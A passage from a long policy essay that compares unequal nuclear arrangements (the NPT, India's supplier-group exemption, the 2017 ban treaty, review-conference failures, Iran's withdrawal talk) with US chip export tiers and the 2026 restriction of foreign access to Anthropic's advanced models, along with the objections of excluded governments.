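Pakistan wanted a similar agreement. In 2004 it had confirmed that its leading nuclear procurement agent, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and American officials cited this record when they refused. But the exemption names India and sets no criteria by which Pakistan could qualify. In the Pakistani magazine article *Joining the Club*, Farooq described the 2005 statement as giving India "virtual nuclear weapons status".

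Pakistan could retaliate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which also works by consensus. Since the 1990s governments had wanted the conference to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In May 2009 Pakistan joined a consensus to begin talks, but later that year it blocked the arrangements for them, and it has obstructed the talks ever since. Its diplomats argued that a ban on new production would preserve India's lead in existing stocks, and that the exemption would widen that lead by letting India burn foreign uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs.

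American critics had already made the second argument, and Pakistan had more reason than they did to worry about it. But Pakistan agreed to negotiate eight months after the exemption, so the exemption cannot fully explain its change of position. Pakistan had asked for limits on existing stocks well before 2008, and it was building reactors to make more plutonium. It had other reasons to want a delay, and the exemption gave it a better justification for one.

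Pakistan also continues to buy reactors from China, over the objections of other suppliers. China says that older agreements cover the sales.

### China and India's bid for membership

India already had most of the trading benefits of membership when it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, but it had no say in the group's rules. Pakistan applied the same month, with Chinese encouragement.

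At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, Wang Qun, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said applicants must have signed the NPT. He called this "a pillar, not something that China set", according to ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club*. China had denounced the treaty and stayed out of it until 1992.

Wang overstated the rule. The group's guidance lists membership in the NPT or an equivalent agreement as one of several factors that members should consider when a state applies. France was still outside the treaty when it helped found the group. China has also argued that if the group admits states outside the NPT, it should apply the same criteria to all of them, which would open the way for Pakistan. That argument is hard to reconcile in principle with Wang's position, although both keep India out for now.

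*China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, also named New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria as opponents in 2016. Dawn reported that most of the reluctant members wanted equal criteria instead of a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally. Turkey and South Africa soon dropped their opposition. Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, drafted criteria meant to apply to every applicant, but some members thought these favoured India.

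India asks the group to judge it on its own record, while Pakistan asks for criteria that do not discriminate. India is thus asking for special treatment in a dispute about equality. Whichever of the two joined first could also veto the other's admission.

In December 2026 India was still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's history, which the IAEA circulated in May, lists 48 members, the same number as in 2016. In June, Slovakia promised only a "constructive approach" to India's bid, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The Indian research centre CAPSS (2026) attributes the delay to the consensus rule and opposition from China and some European states. Hibbs adds that several governments that publicly support India do not want to admit India yet, partly because they found it difficult to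 work with in other export control groups.

The delay does little harm to India's trade. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell it uranium (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). Hibbs thinks India wants membership partly for its standing as a great power, which would explain why the exemption did not satisfy India.

### India, the NPT and the 2017 ban

India has not withdrawn its charge against the NPT. In 2005, shortly before the agreement with Bush, Manmohan Singh repeated that the treaty was "unequal and discriminatory", as IDSA (2005) reported. In October 2014 a UN committee voted 164 to 3 to keep a call for all remaining states to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, with India, Israel and North Korea voting against. The Indian delegate said there was "no question" of joining on those terms, according to domain-b's *Joining nuclear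 ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet* (2014).

The delegate explained that nuclear weapons were "an integral part of India's national security" and would remain so until disarmament was global and non-discriminatory. The five nuclear-weapon states defend their arsenals in much the same way. In 1967 Trivedi had asked for a treaty that India could sign, with equal limits on everyone. India now has nuclear weapons, so it would have to give up far more under equal limits than in 1967.

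In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party and gives none of them special status. India boycotted the negotiations and announced that it would not join. It said that the treaty lacked proper verification and that the Conference on Disarmament, where India has a veto, was the right place to negotiate disarmament.

India may have been sincere in its old complaint and still refused to join, because none of the other nuclear-armed states joined either, and by signing India would have disarmed alone, next to China and Pakistan. But India's refusal shows that equal rules on paper are not enough to bring it into a treaty, and that its government now believes its security depends on weapons it once said it did not want.

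## Protest by states that accepted the NPT

Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the NPT when the General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968. All four later joined it, and so did most of the other states that had called it unequal. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never been parties. Many of the states that joined still thought the treaty unfair, and they have said so at its conferences ever since.

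### Why they joined

South Africa was a threat to Tanzania and Zambia. Its forces had raided Zambia in the 1980s, and it had secretly built nuclear weapons. In September 1990 it offered to join the NPT if the other states of southern Africa did the same. Tanzania and Zambia joined in May 1991 and South Africa in July. The treaty as a whole is unequal, but the exchange between neighbours is equal. Each promises the other, as well as the five nuclear powers, not to acquire nuclear weapons.

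West Germany and Japan had American protection. Conservative politicians in West Germany compared the treaty to the Versailles settlement of 1919, and the country signed only after a change of government in 1969. Japan signed in February 1970, stating that the nuclear powers should eventually end the discrimination by giving up their weapons, and did not ratify for another six years. Both countries could have built a bomb, but doing so would have put at risk their alliances with the United States, which already gave them most of what a bomb could.

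Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but withheld ratification for over twelve years because Israel had not joined. In 1981 it ratified without gaining equality with Israel, which was still outside the treaty. Egypt was seeking reactors for nuclear power stations, and the suppliers wanted it inside the treaty.

The promise of disarmament in Article VI was probably a weaker reason to join than any of these, since it had no deadline. It mattered more after a state had joined, because a member could accuse the nuclear powers of breaking it, which China in 1963 and India in 1968 could not do.

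### The bargain of 1995

The treaty's first twenty-five years ended in 1995, and its parties met in New York that April and May to decide how long to extend it. The five nuclear-weapon states wanted to make it permanent. Indonesia and ten other states proposed successive twenty-five-year terms, with a majority able to end the treaty after each one. Members without nuclear weapons could then have reviewed the record on disarmament before renewing their promise not to acquire them.

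Thomas Graham led the American effort at the conference. Graham and Shaw (1998), in *Nearing a Fork in the Road*, describe a worldwide diplomatic campaign for permanent extension without conditions. The campaign succeeded well enough that Canada could submit a proposal for permanent extension with more than a hundred co-sponsors, a majority of the parties. The five powers could therefore have won a vote. But dozens of members might have voted against them, and a treaty made permanent in that way would have had less authority. The five had good reason to pay for an agreement without a vote, and they offered three things:

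- A statement of principles and objectives set out a programme for disarmament. It called for a test ban by 1996, early talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals. It also called for further steps on security assurances.
- Conferences would continue to review the treaty every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before. They would look ahead to new measures as well as back at old ones.
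- A resolution on the Middle East, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, called for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It urged every state in the region to accept inspections but did not name Israel. Arab governments had made clear that they would not agree to permanent extension without some such step.

The extension was legally binding. The promises were political, and no penalty attached to breaking them.

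South Africa did much to bring the two sides together. The apartheid government had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Nelson Mandela's government had taken office in 1994. Mandela's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported permanent extension and proposed linking it to a set of principles and a stronger review process. Graham and Shaw credit South Africa with leading many African and other states into the coalition, helped by Mandela's stature and its record as the first country to dismantle a nuclear arsenal. Graham was on the winning side and had reason to praise an ally. But South Africa's position still carries some weight, because its new leaders had lived under actual apartheid and judged an unequal treaty worth keeping.

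Indonesia, which had wanted fixed terms, got a further concession. According to Graham and Shaw, the concession tied the principles to the new review process, so that later conferences would check whether governments had kept them.

In return, the members gave up the power to let the treaty lapse, and with it the ability to apply pressure together. A dissatisfied state could now leave alone, at great risk to itself, or withhold its agreement at a review conference. The Indian institute MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* describes the extension as a formal renunciation of nuclear weapons, however serious a state's security threats. That overstates the commitment, because any party can still withdraw.

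The power they gave up, to end the treaty, was also hard to use. If the treaty had lapsed, the neighbours of every non-nuclear state would have been free to arm, and the five powers would have kept their weapons. Carrying out a threat to end it would have hurt many of the states making the threat more than the five powers. The members probably got about as much as they could for giving up this power, though what they received was promises.

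Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, said the members were emphatic that permanent extension was "not a carte blanche" for the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly forever, but India read the decision as permission to do so.

### What became of the promises

| Promised in 1995 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A test ban by 1996 | Governments finished the CTBT on time, but it has not taken effect |
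| A ban on producing nuclear material for weapons | The Geneva conference has never negotiated one |
| Systematic reductions in nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia have cut theirs by well over half, but their last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026 |
| Further steps on security assurances | No general treaty binds the five powers not to threaten non-nuclear states |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No zone exists, and Israel stays away from the UN talks on creating one |

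Three years after the extension, eight governments decided that the nuclear powers were disarming too slowly. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden issued a joint declaration on 9 June 1998, three days after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1172. They asked every nuclear-armed state to do what the Council had asked of India and Pakistan, calling on the five nuclear-weapon states and on India, Israel and Pakistan to commit clearly to eliminating their arsenals. They also proposed intermediate measures, such as taking weapons off alert. The group became known as the New Agenda Coalition, and Slovenia and Sweden have since left it.

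The coalition had its largest success at the 2000 review conference, where it negotiated directly with the five powers and the conference agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament. The five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which is firmer than Article VI, where the parties promise only to negotiate. Under other steps, governments were to bring the CTBT into force, conclude a ban on producing weapons material within five years, and preserve the 1972 treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences.

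The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002. The Bush administration also opposed the CTBT and said it no longer supported all thirteen steps. At the next conference, in 2005, South African delegate Abdul Minty said his delegation had wanted to build on the results of 1995 and 2000 (South African Government, *Closing Statement by South Africa at the 2005 NPT Review Conference*, 2005). The conference ended without a substantive agreement. The members had obtained better promises in 2000 than in 1995 but had no more power to enforce them.

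In 2010 the parties did agree on a plan of 64 actions and on holding a conference in 2012 about the Middle East zone. The conference did not take place, and in April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in Geneva in protest, though Egypt stayed in the treaty.

### The failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026

None of the three NPT review conferences since 2010 has produced an agreed document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each failure to a deadlock over a single regional issue. He concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. If he is right, the monopoly charge had little to do with the failures.

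The facts mostly support him on who prevented agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement by rejecting a plan for the long-delayed Middle East conference. In 2022 Russia did so by objecting to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia. In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran. The states that complained most about inequality had generally wanted an agreed document.

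But the 2015 dispute was also about unequal treatment. Arab governments had accepted the treaty's permanent extension partly because of the Middle East resolution, and twenty years later Israel still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. In its *Statement on the 2015 NPT Review Conference* (2015), Pugwash, an international group of scientists, complained that some states were "shielding" a non-member's nuclear weapons in the region.

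Disarmament campaigners reported, perhaps not word for word, that Minty told the 2015 conference that the treaty had come to resemble minority rule in apartheid South Africa, with the will of a few prevailing. South Africa made a similar complaint in writing at the next conference. Its *South African National Statement to Main Committee II* says that the nuclear powers had asked others to do ever more against proliferation "without Nuclear Weapon States delivering on their end of the bargain". If Minty did make the comparison, he was asking the five powers to disarm as South Africa had, whereas Jaswant Singh had used the word "apartheid" to defend an arsenal.

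South Africa's other statements in 2022 were less careful. Its *South African National Statement for Main Committee I* describes the disarmament article as the only one in the treaty without progress in fifty years, although the two largest arsenals had shrunk greatly since the 1980s. After the conference failed, its *International Relations and Cooperation on conclusion of the 10th Review Conference* blamed all five nuclear powers for refusing any tangible progress on disarmament, although Russia alone had blocked the final text. The criticism is fairer as an explanation of why so few governments regretted losing that text.

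The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put his final draft to a decision because he could see it would fail. He said his aim had been "to make everyone equally unhappy". The draft had shrunk from thirteen pages to eight, largely because of the nuclear powers. According to the Arms Control Association, they disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

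The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first and last drafts. The list includes criticism of governments that were expanding and modernising their arsenals, a successor to the expired American-Russian treaty, no first use, and stronger language on binding security assurances. It also includes the principle that indefinite extension of the NPT does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which Dhanapala had said all the members insisted on in 1995. The principle was removed even though the draft was not binding, and the conference never adopted the draft.

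Non-nuclear states had also wanted the five powers to answer questions about their disarmament in front of the other members. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), by a scholar who was present, describes how this proposal was weakened. Earlier drafts required the five to present national reports in open, interactive sessions in every five-year cycle. The last draft required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary", which would probably have excluded international organisations and campaigners. Many delegations blamed the change on lobbying by the nuclear powers. By the end, even the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the draft passed. The best reply to Goodman is therefore that the dispute over Iran prevented agreement, but by then the draft offered little to the states that might have fought for it.

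Ireland said on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition that the nuclear powers should have shown more flexibility, since many states without nuclear weapons had. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their obligations if the nuclear powers did not. So far, though, the other states have mostly kept them. The next review conference will not meet until 2031.

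### The ban treaty of 2017

Some members were already pursuing a ban on nuclear weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers. By the end of the 2015 conference, 107 states had joined a pledge, first made by Austria, to work for a legal ban, according to the news agency IPS (2015). The conference's failed draft had recommended a UN working group on disarmament. The General Assembly set one up anyway, and in 2016 the group recommended negotiations on a ban. Governments could negotiate it in the General Assembly, where a majority was enough and no nuclear power had a veto.

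The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted on 7 July 2017, forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state may join if it takes its weapons out of service and destroys them by an agreed deadline. Under the text printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the parties must designate a "competent international authority" to verify this. India's complaint about verification was partly fair, because the treaty names no inspectors and leaves the details for later.

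The treaty took effect in January 2021, and in September 2025 the share of the world's states that had signed or joined it passed half (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*, 2025). When Tonga became the hundredth state to sign or join, the treaty had 75 full parties and 25 states that had signed but not ratified (The Simons Foundation, *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty*). The total had reached 101 by December 2026 (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026).

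None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither have the other NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear weapons. China did not take part in the negotiations, although it had proposed total prohibition in 1963. Most of the members already belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones and gave up very little by joining. The split is between states that nuclear weapons protect and those they do not, roughly the division Singh called apartheid.

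The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in 2017 that they would never join it. They argued that a ban did not address the dangers that made deterrence necessary, that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years, and that the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon. In October 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states said that the treaty contradicted the NPT and could undermine it. They also said that it did not bind them and could not come to do so through customary international law.

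They were right that the treaty does not bind them, and it has not removed any weapons so far. The claim that it undermines the NPT is weaker. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports opponents' fear that the treaty will deepen existing divisions, but those divisions are older than the treaty. Its parties must keep their inspection agreements with the IAEA, and none has left the NPT because of it. Singh's question also applies to the argument from deterrence. If deterrence works for these governments, why should others do without it?

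The ban's supporters hope to make nuclear weapons disreputable even where they remain legal, much as the three powers had used the partial test ban against China's bomb. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, the members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presided. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the members also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. They agreed on all of this by consensus, which is much easier to reach when no nuclear powers take part.

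### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iranian politicians ask what a state gains from a treaty that opens its plants to inspectors and does not stop nuclear-armed states from bombing them. Their complaint is more about unequal security than unequal obligations, and the treaty does not adequately address it.

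On 20 September 2026, members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT to the body that sets parliament's agenda, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Supporters argued that staying in the treaty would "bring nothing but losses" (John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026)). Nine days later, the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider withdrawal (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In mid-November another member, Qashqavi, called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

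The grievance is real, and attacks on inspected facilities are a plausible example of the "extraordinary events" that permit withdrawal. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel first attacked, and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed. Iran's criticism of the nuclear powers is also selective. According to the United Nations summary, its delegate accused the United States, Britain, France and their allies at the close of the 2026 conference of violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals. The summary records no such accusation against Russia or China.

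With the bills still pending, the threat looks more like a bargaining position than a decision. Qashqavi spoke of withdrawal and set out Iran's conditions for resuming diplomacy in the same remarks. According to the Egyptian newspaper Veto, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said in September that Iran would not leave the treaty because higher officials had instructed against it. He thought that even discussing withdrawal could harm Iran, and that it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

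## Restricted access to advanced AI and the states that object

American export rules, and the decisions of a few American companies about who gets their strongest models, divide countries into those that may use advanced AI and those that may not. No treaty does this, so an excluded government cannot refuse to sign one, the way China refused to sign the test ban. It can complain, bargain or look for another supplier.

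### Three tiers of chip buyers

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Developers need these chips in large numbers to train and run powerful models. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its regulation, usually called the AI diffusion rule, put countries in three tiers.

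| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Roughly 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with ways to get more |
| Bottom | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

India's tier could change, unlike its class under the NPT, but Washington set the terms. A government could double its country's allowance by signing a security arrangement with Washington, and companies that met American security standards could build larger data centres there.

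The rule also split the European Union, putting ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by lowering them to "second-tier status", which had been much of those countries' own complaint.

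Washington kept the older controls on China but changed them repeatedly. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it was allowing those sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent.

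Washington now prefers to make separate deals on AI with other countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, rejected multilateral governance of AI in favour of bilateral agreements when he spoke at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay in a Pakistani magazine (Ahmad, 2026).

### From selected users to Americans only

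Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos in April 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that the company at first thought such models too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave a preview version to about 50 partners to look for flaws in their own systems. In early June it said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

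On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, but it has filters that block dangerous requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Approved users got a new version of Mythos with some of the filters removed.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut both models down for everyone (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that rival models shared it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026),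 the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The diffusion rule had favoured eighteen allies, but the June order treated Britain and China alike. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government spent a weekend asking for an exemption and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. Britain was asking for the kind of exception that the nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008.

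The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on 26 June. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had restored Mythos to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for the rest.

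Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and it hoped the result might become a template for global coordination. All four companies are American, so other governments that adopted the template would be following rules they had no part in drafting.

In a similar case that month, the government barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6 but later relented, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

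Companies also exclude some countries on their own initiative. Anthropic bars the use of its models in certain regions, and in November 2026 it clarified which people and businesses the ban covers. OpenAI began screening outside services that give users direct access to its models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026).

### What the excluded governments say

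Unequal possession is the most common of the four complaints, although most governments making it want to use advanced AI and do not insist on owning it. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for AI to be democratised and to serve the Global South. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June, he asked for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, a UN panel warned that the uneven spread of AI might worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, estimates that the United States controls 75 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 per cent and Europe less than 5 per cent.

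These complaints are closer to India's talk of "atomic apartheid" in 1967, which concerned civil technology, than to Jaswant Singh's defence of an arsenal in 1998. The NPT left most civil uses of nuclear energy alone, but the civil and military uses of AI are harder to separate. A bank that loses access to Mythos because the model could help an attacker also can't use it to protect its own systems.

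European officials complained mainly about unequal rules. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports the Commission as saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Al Jazeera that a solution should not be "discriminatory against partners" (Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026)). That wording leaves room to discriminate against countries that are not partners.

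Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). The Commission had said almost the same about chips in January 2025. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, objected that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally" (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). They objected more to Europe's place in the ranking than to the ranking itself.

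Under the NPT, the security complaint was that a state would give up a weapon its rival kept, whereas governments now worry about relying on an AI service that another government can switch off. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the order showed how relying too heavily on certain models leaves countries vulnerable. India discovered the same vulnerability when American fuel stopped arriving at its Tarapur reactors.

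China makes the complaint about rule-making most consistently. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "technological monopolies" and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China used similar language about nuclear weapons in 1963, though it now has the second-largest share of AI technology. Beijing also keeps the main American chatbots from its own public, so its objection to barriers is selective.

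Countries with much less AI have stronger grounds for this complaint. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how the United States and China build, test and govern AI.

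But a say in how AI is governed would not satisfy everyone. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a conference in Shanghai in July that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He wanted countries to be able to take part in the AI economy first. Castro had made a similar argument for Brazil about pollution controls.

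Ahmad explicitly compares access to American AI with "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology under supervision. He argues that the United States only "leased" this expertise and kept the right to take it back. Pakistan lost American aid over its nuclear programme, and he thinks any university or hospital that builds on an American AI model runs the same risk of being cut off.

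He is right that conditional supply creates dependence. But he leaves out that Pakistan was secretly working on a bomb when it lost the aid. The United States and its allies also shared more than he acknowledges, and they tightened their rules after India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of the limited first release of Mythos can argue that some users need access before others. If a model that finds flaws in software used by hospitals and banks is released to everyone at once, attackers can exploit the flaws before anyone repairs them. Giving selected defenders a head start also helps people without access, because a repair to widely used software protects all its users. This is a stronger case for inequality than the nuclear powers usually had, since India got no benefit from American warheads.

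The argument supports choosing users by what they protect and how well they guard the model, and nationality is a poor substitute for those criteria. The June order shut out allied institutions that Anthropic had already approved, along with foreign engineers who worked on the models. In an open letter, more than 170 technology executives complained that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools.

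Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the order "hasty and uninformed". The government did have reason to act quickly, because officials who believe they have found a way round a model's safeguards cannot spend weeks deciding which foreigners to trust, and it lifted the order after eighteen days. But the same urgency would have justified a brief suspension for everyone, and the government exempted Americans.

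Company control of access also has critics. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that Anthropic was taking on "the functions of a government". Foreign governments have no more say in Anthropic's list of partners than they have in an American export order.

The security case for chip controls is that they slow China's development of models for cyberattack and military use. Chips are also easier to count and trace than software. Limits on third countries can be part of that case, because a buyer in one country can pass chips to another. Washington weakened the case when it sold China restricted chips for a share of the revenue, because the chips are just as useful to the Chinese army with the fee as without it.

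The United States has also stated an aim besides security. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In 1962, McNamara similarly told Kennedy that a nuclear test ban would favour the United States because it was ahead. These statements don't show that the dangers were invented, but they give excluded states a reason to suspect the motive for the restrictions.

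### What governments did about it

Many governments presented their AI projects as a response to the June order. The dates show that most of them had started earlier.

| Government | Before 12 June 2026 | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, is already in talks to nearly double its valuation | The prime minister announces a Mistral-based tool for the civil service |
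| European Union | In February 2025 the Commission announces a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres | Virkkunen urges swift action to reduce dependence on foreign technology |
| Canada | Carney proposes that "middle powers" share computing resources | Carney cites the order as evidence of over-reliance |
| India | In March 2024 the cabinet approves a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion | Modi asks the G7 for broad access |
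| China | In July 2025 Li proposes a world AI organisation | President Xi Jinping announces its creation |

The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced the civil service tool on 16 June, four days after the order, and said that France could not rely on "the goodwill of certain partners". Four days was too short a time for the government to have chosen and prepared the tool in response to the order. Lecornu also said that the domestic intelligence agency had picked a French company to replace the American firm Palantir. Palantir answered that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, remained fully in effect.

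The order did increase demand for alternatives. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a "huge" number of inquiries. It had recently bought the German firm Aleph Alpha, so its attempt to build a transatlantic competitor was also under way before the order.

India's conduct is a clearer test, because Washington withdrew the tiers in May 2025. At the end of that month, the Indian government announced that its programme's shared computing capacity had passed 34,000 chips, when it might have slowed the programme if the tiers had driven it. India had wanted its own capacity before the tiers existed, partly because of earlier refusals. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer for a research institute, and Indian engineers built their own.

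China had subsidised its chip industry since at least 2014, eight years before the American controls. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in August 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. If China had objected only to being cut off, it would have welcomed the supply. It already wanted to make its own chips, and the controls gave it a better reason to accept the cost. Lifting them did not remove that reason, because Washington could impose them again.

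The same is true of the June order. Washington restored access within three weeks, but Winter-Levy describes foreign governments as still "scrambling to respond" in October. Washington had kept the power to issue another order, so their persistence does not show that the complaint was a pretext.

Chip smuggling follows more directly from exclusion, since few buyers would pay a smuggler for chips they could order openly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. The buyers wanted computing power, and their purchases are weak evidence of whether they thought the rules unfair.

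Governments can also turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines, and nobody can switch off a copy remotely. But some users had chosen them before the June order and for other reasons. Singapore's national AI programme moved from an American open model to Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025, largely because Qwen handled Southeast Asian languages better.

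How much a country loses by being excluded depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a government that loses access to an American model can make do with a Chinese one. If it grows, Winter-Levy expects a world of "AI haves and have-nots", and advises governments to find a part of the supply chain that the United States needs from them. Carney's plan would use the middle powers' technology companies as this kind of leverage.

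By July 2026, twenty-nine countries had joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members. Xi called it an answer "to the call of the Global South" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. China had proposed the organization eleven months before the June order, but the order can only have made it easier to recruit members.

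The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, along with a regular dialogue open to every member state. It approved the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel and the dialogue give more countries a voice, but neither can make an American company or the Commerce Department restore access to a model.

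## Proposed AI agreements among a few developers or governments

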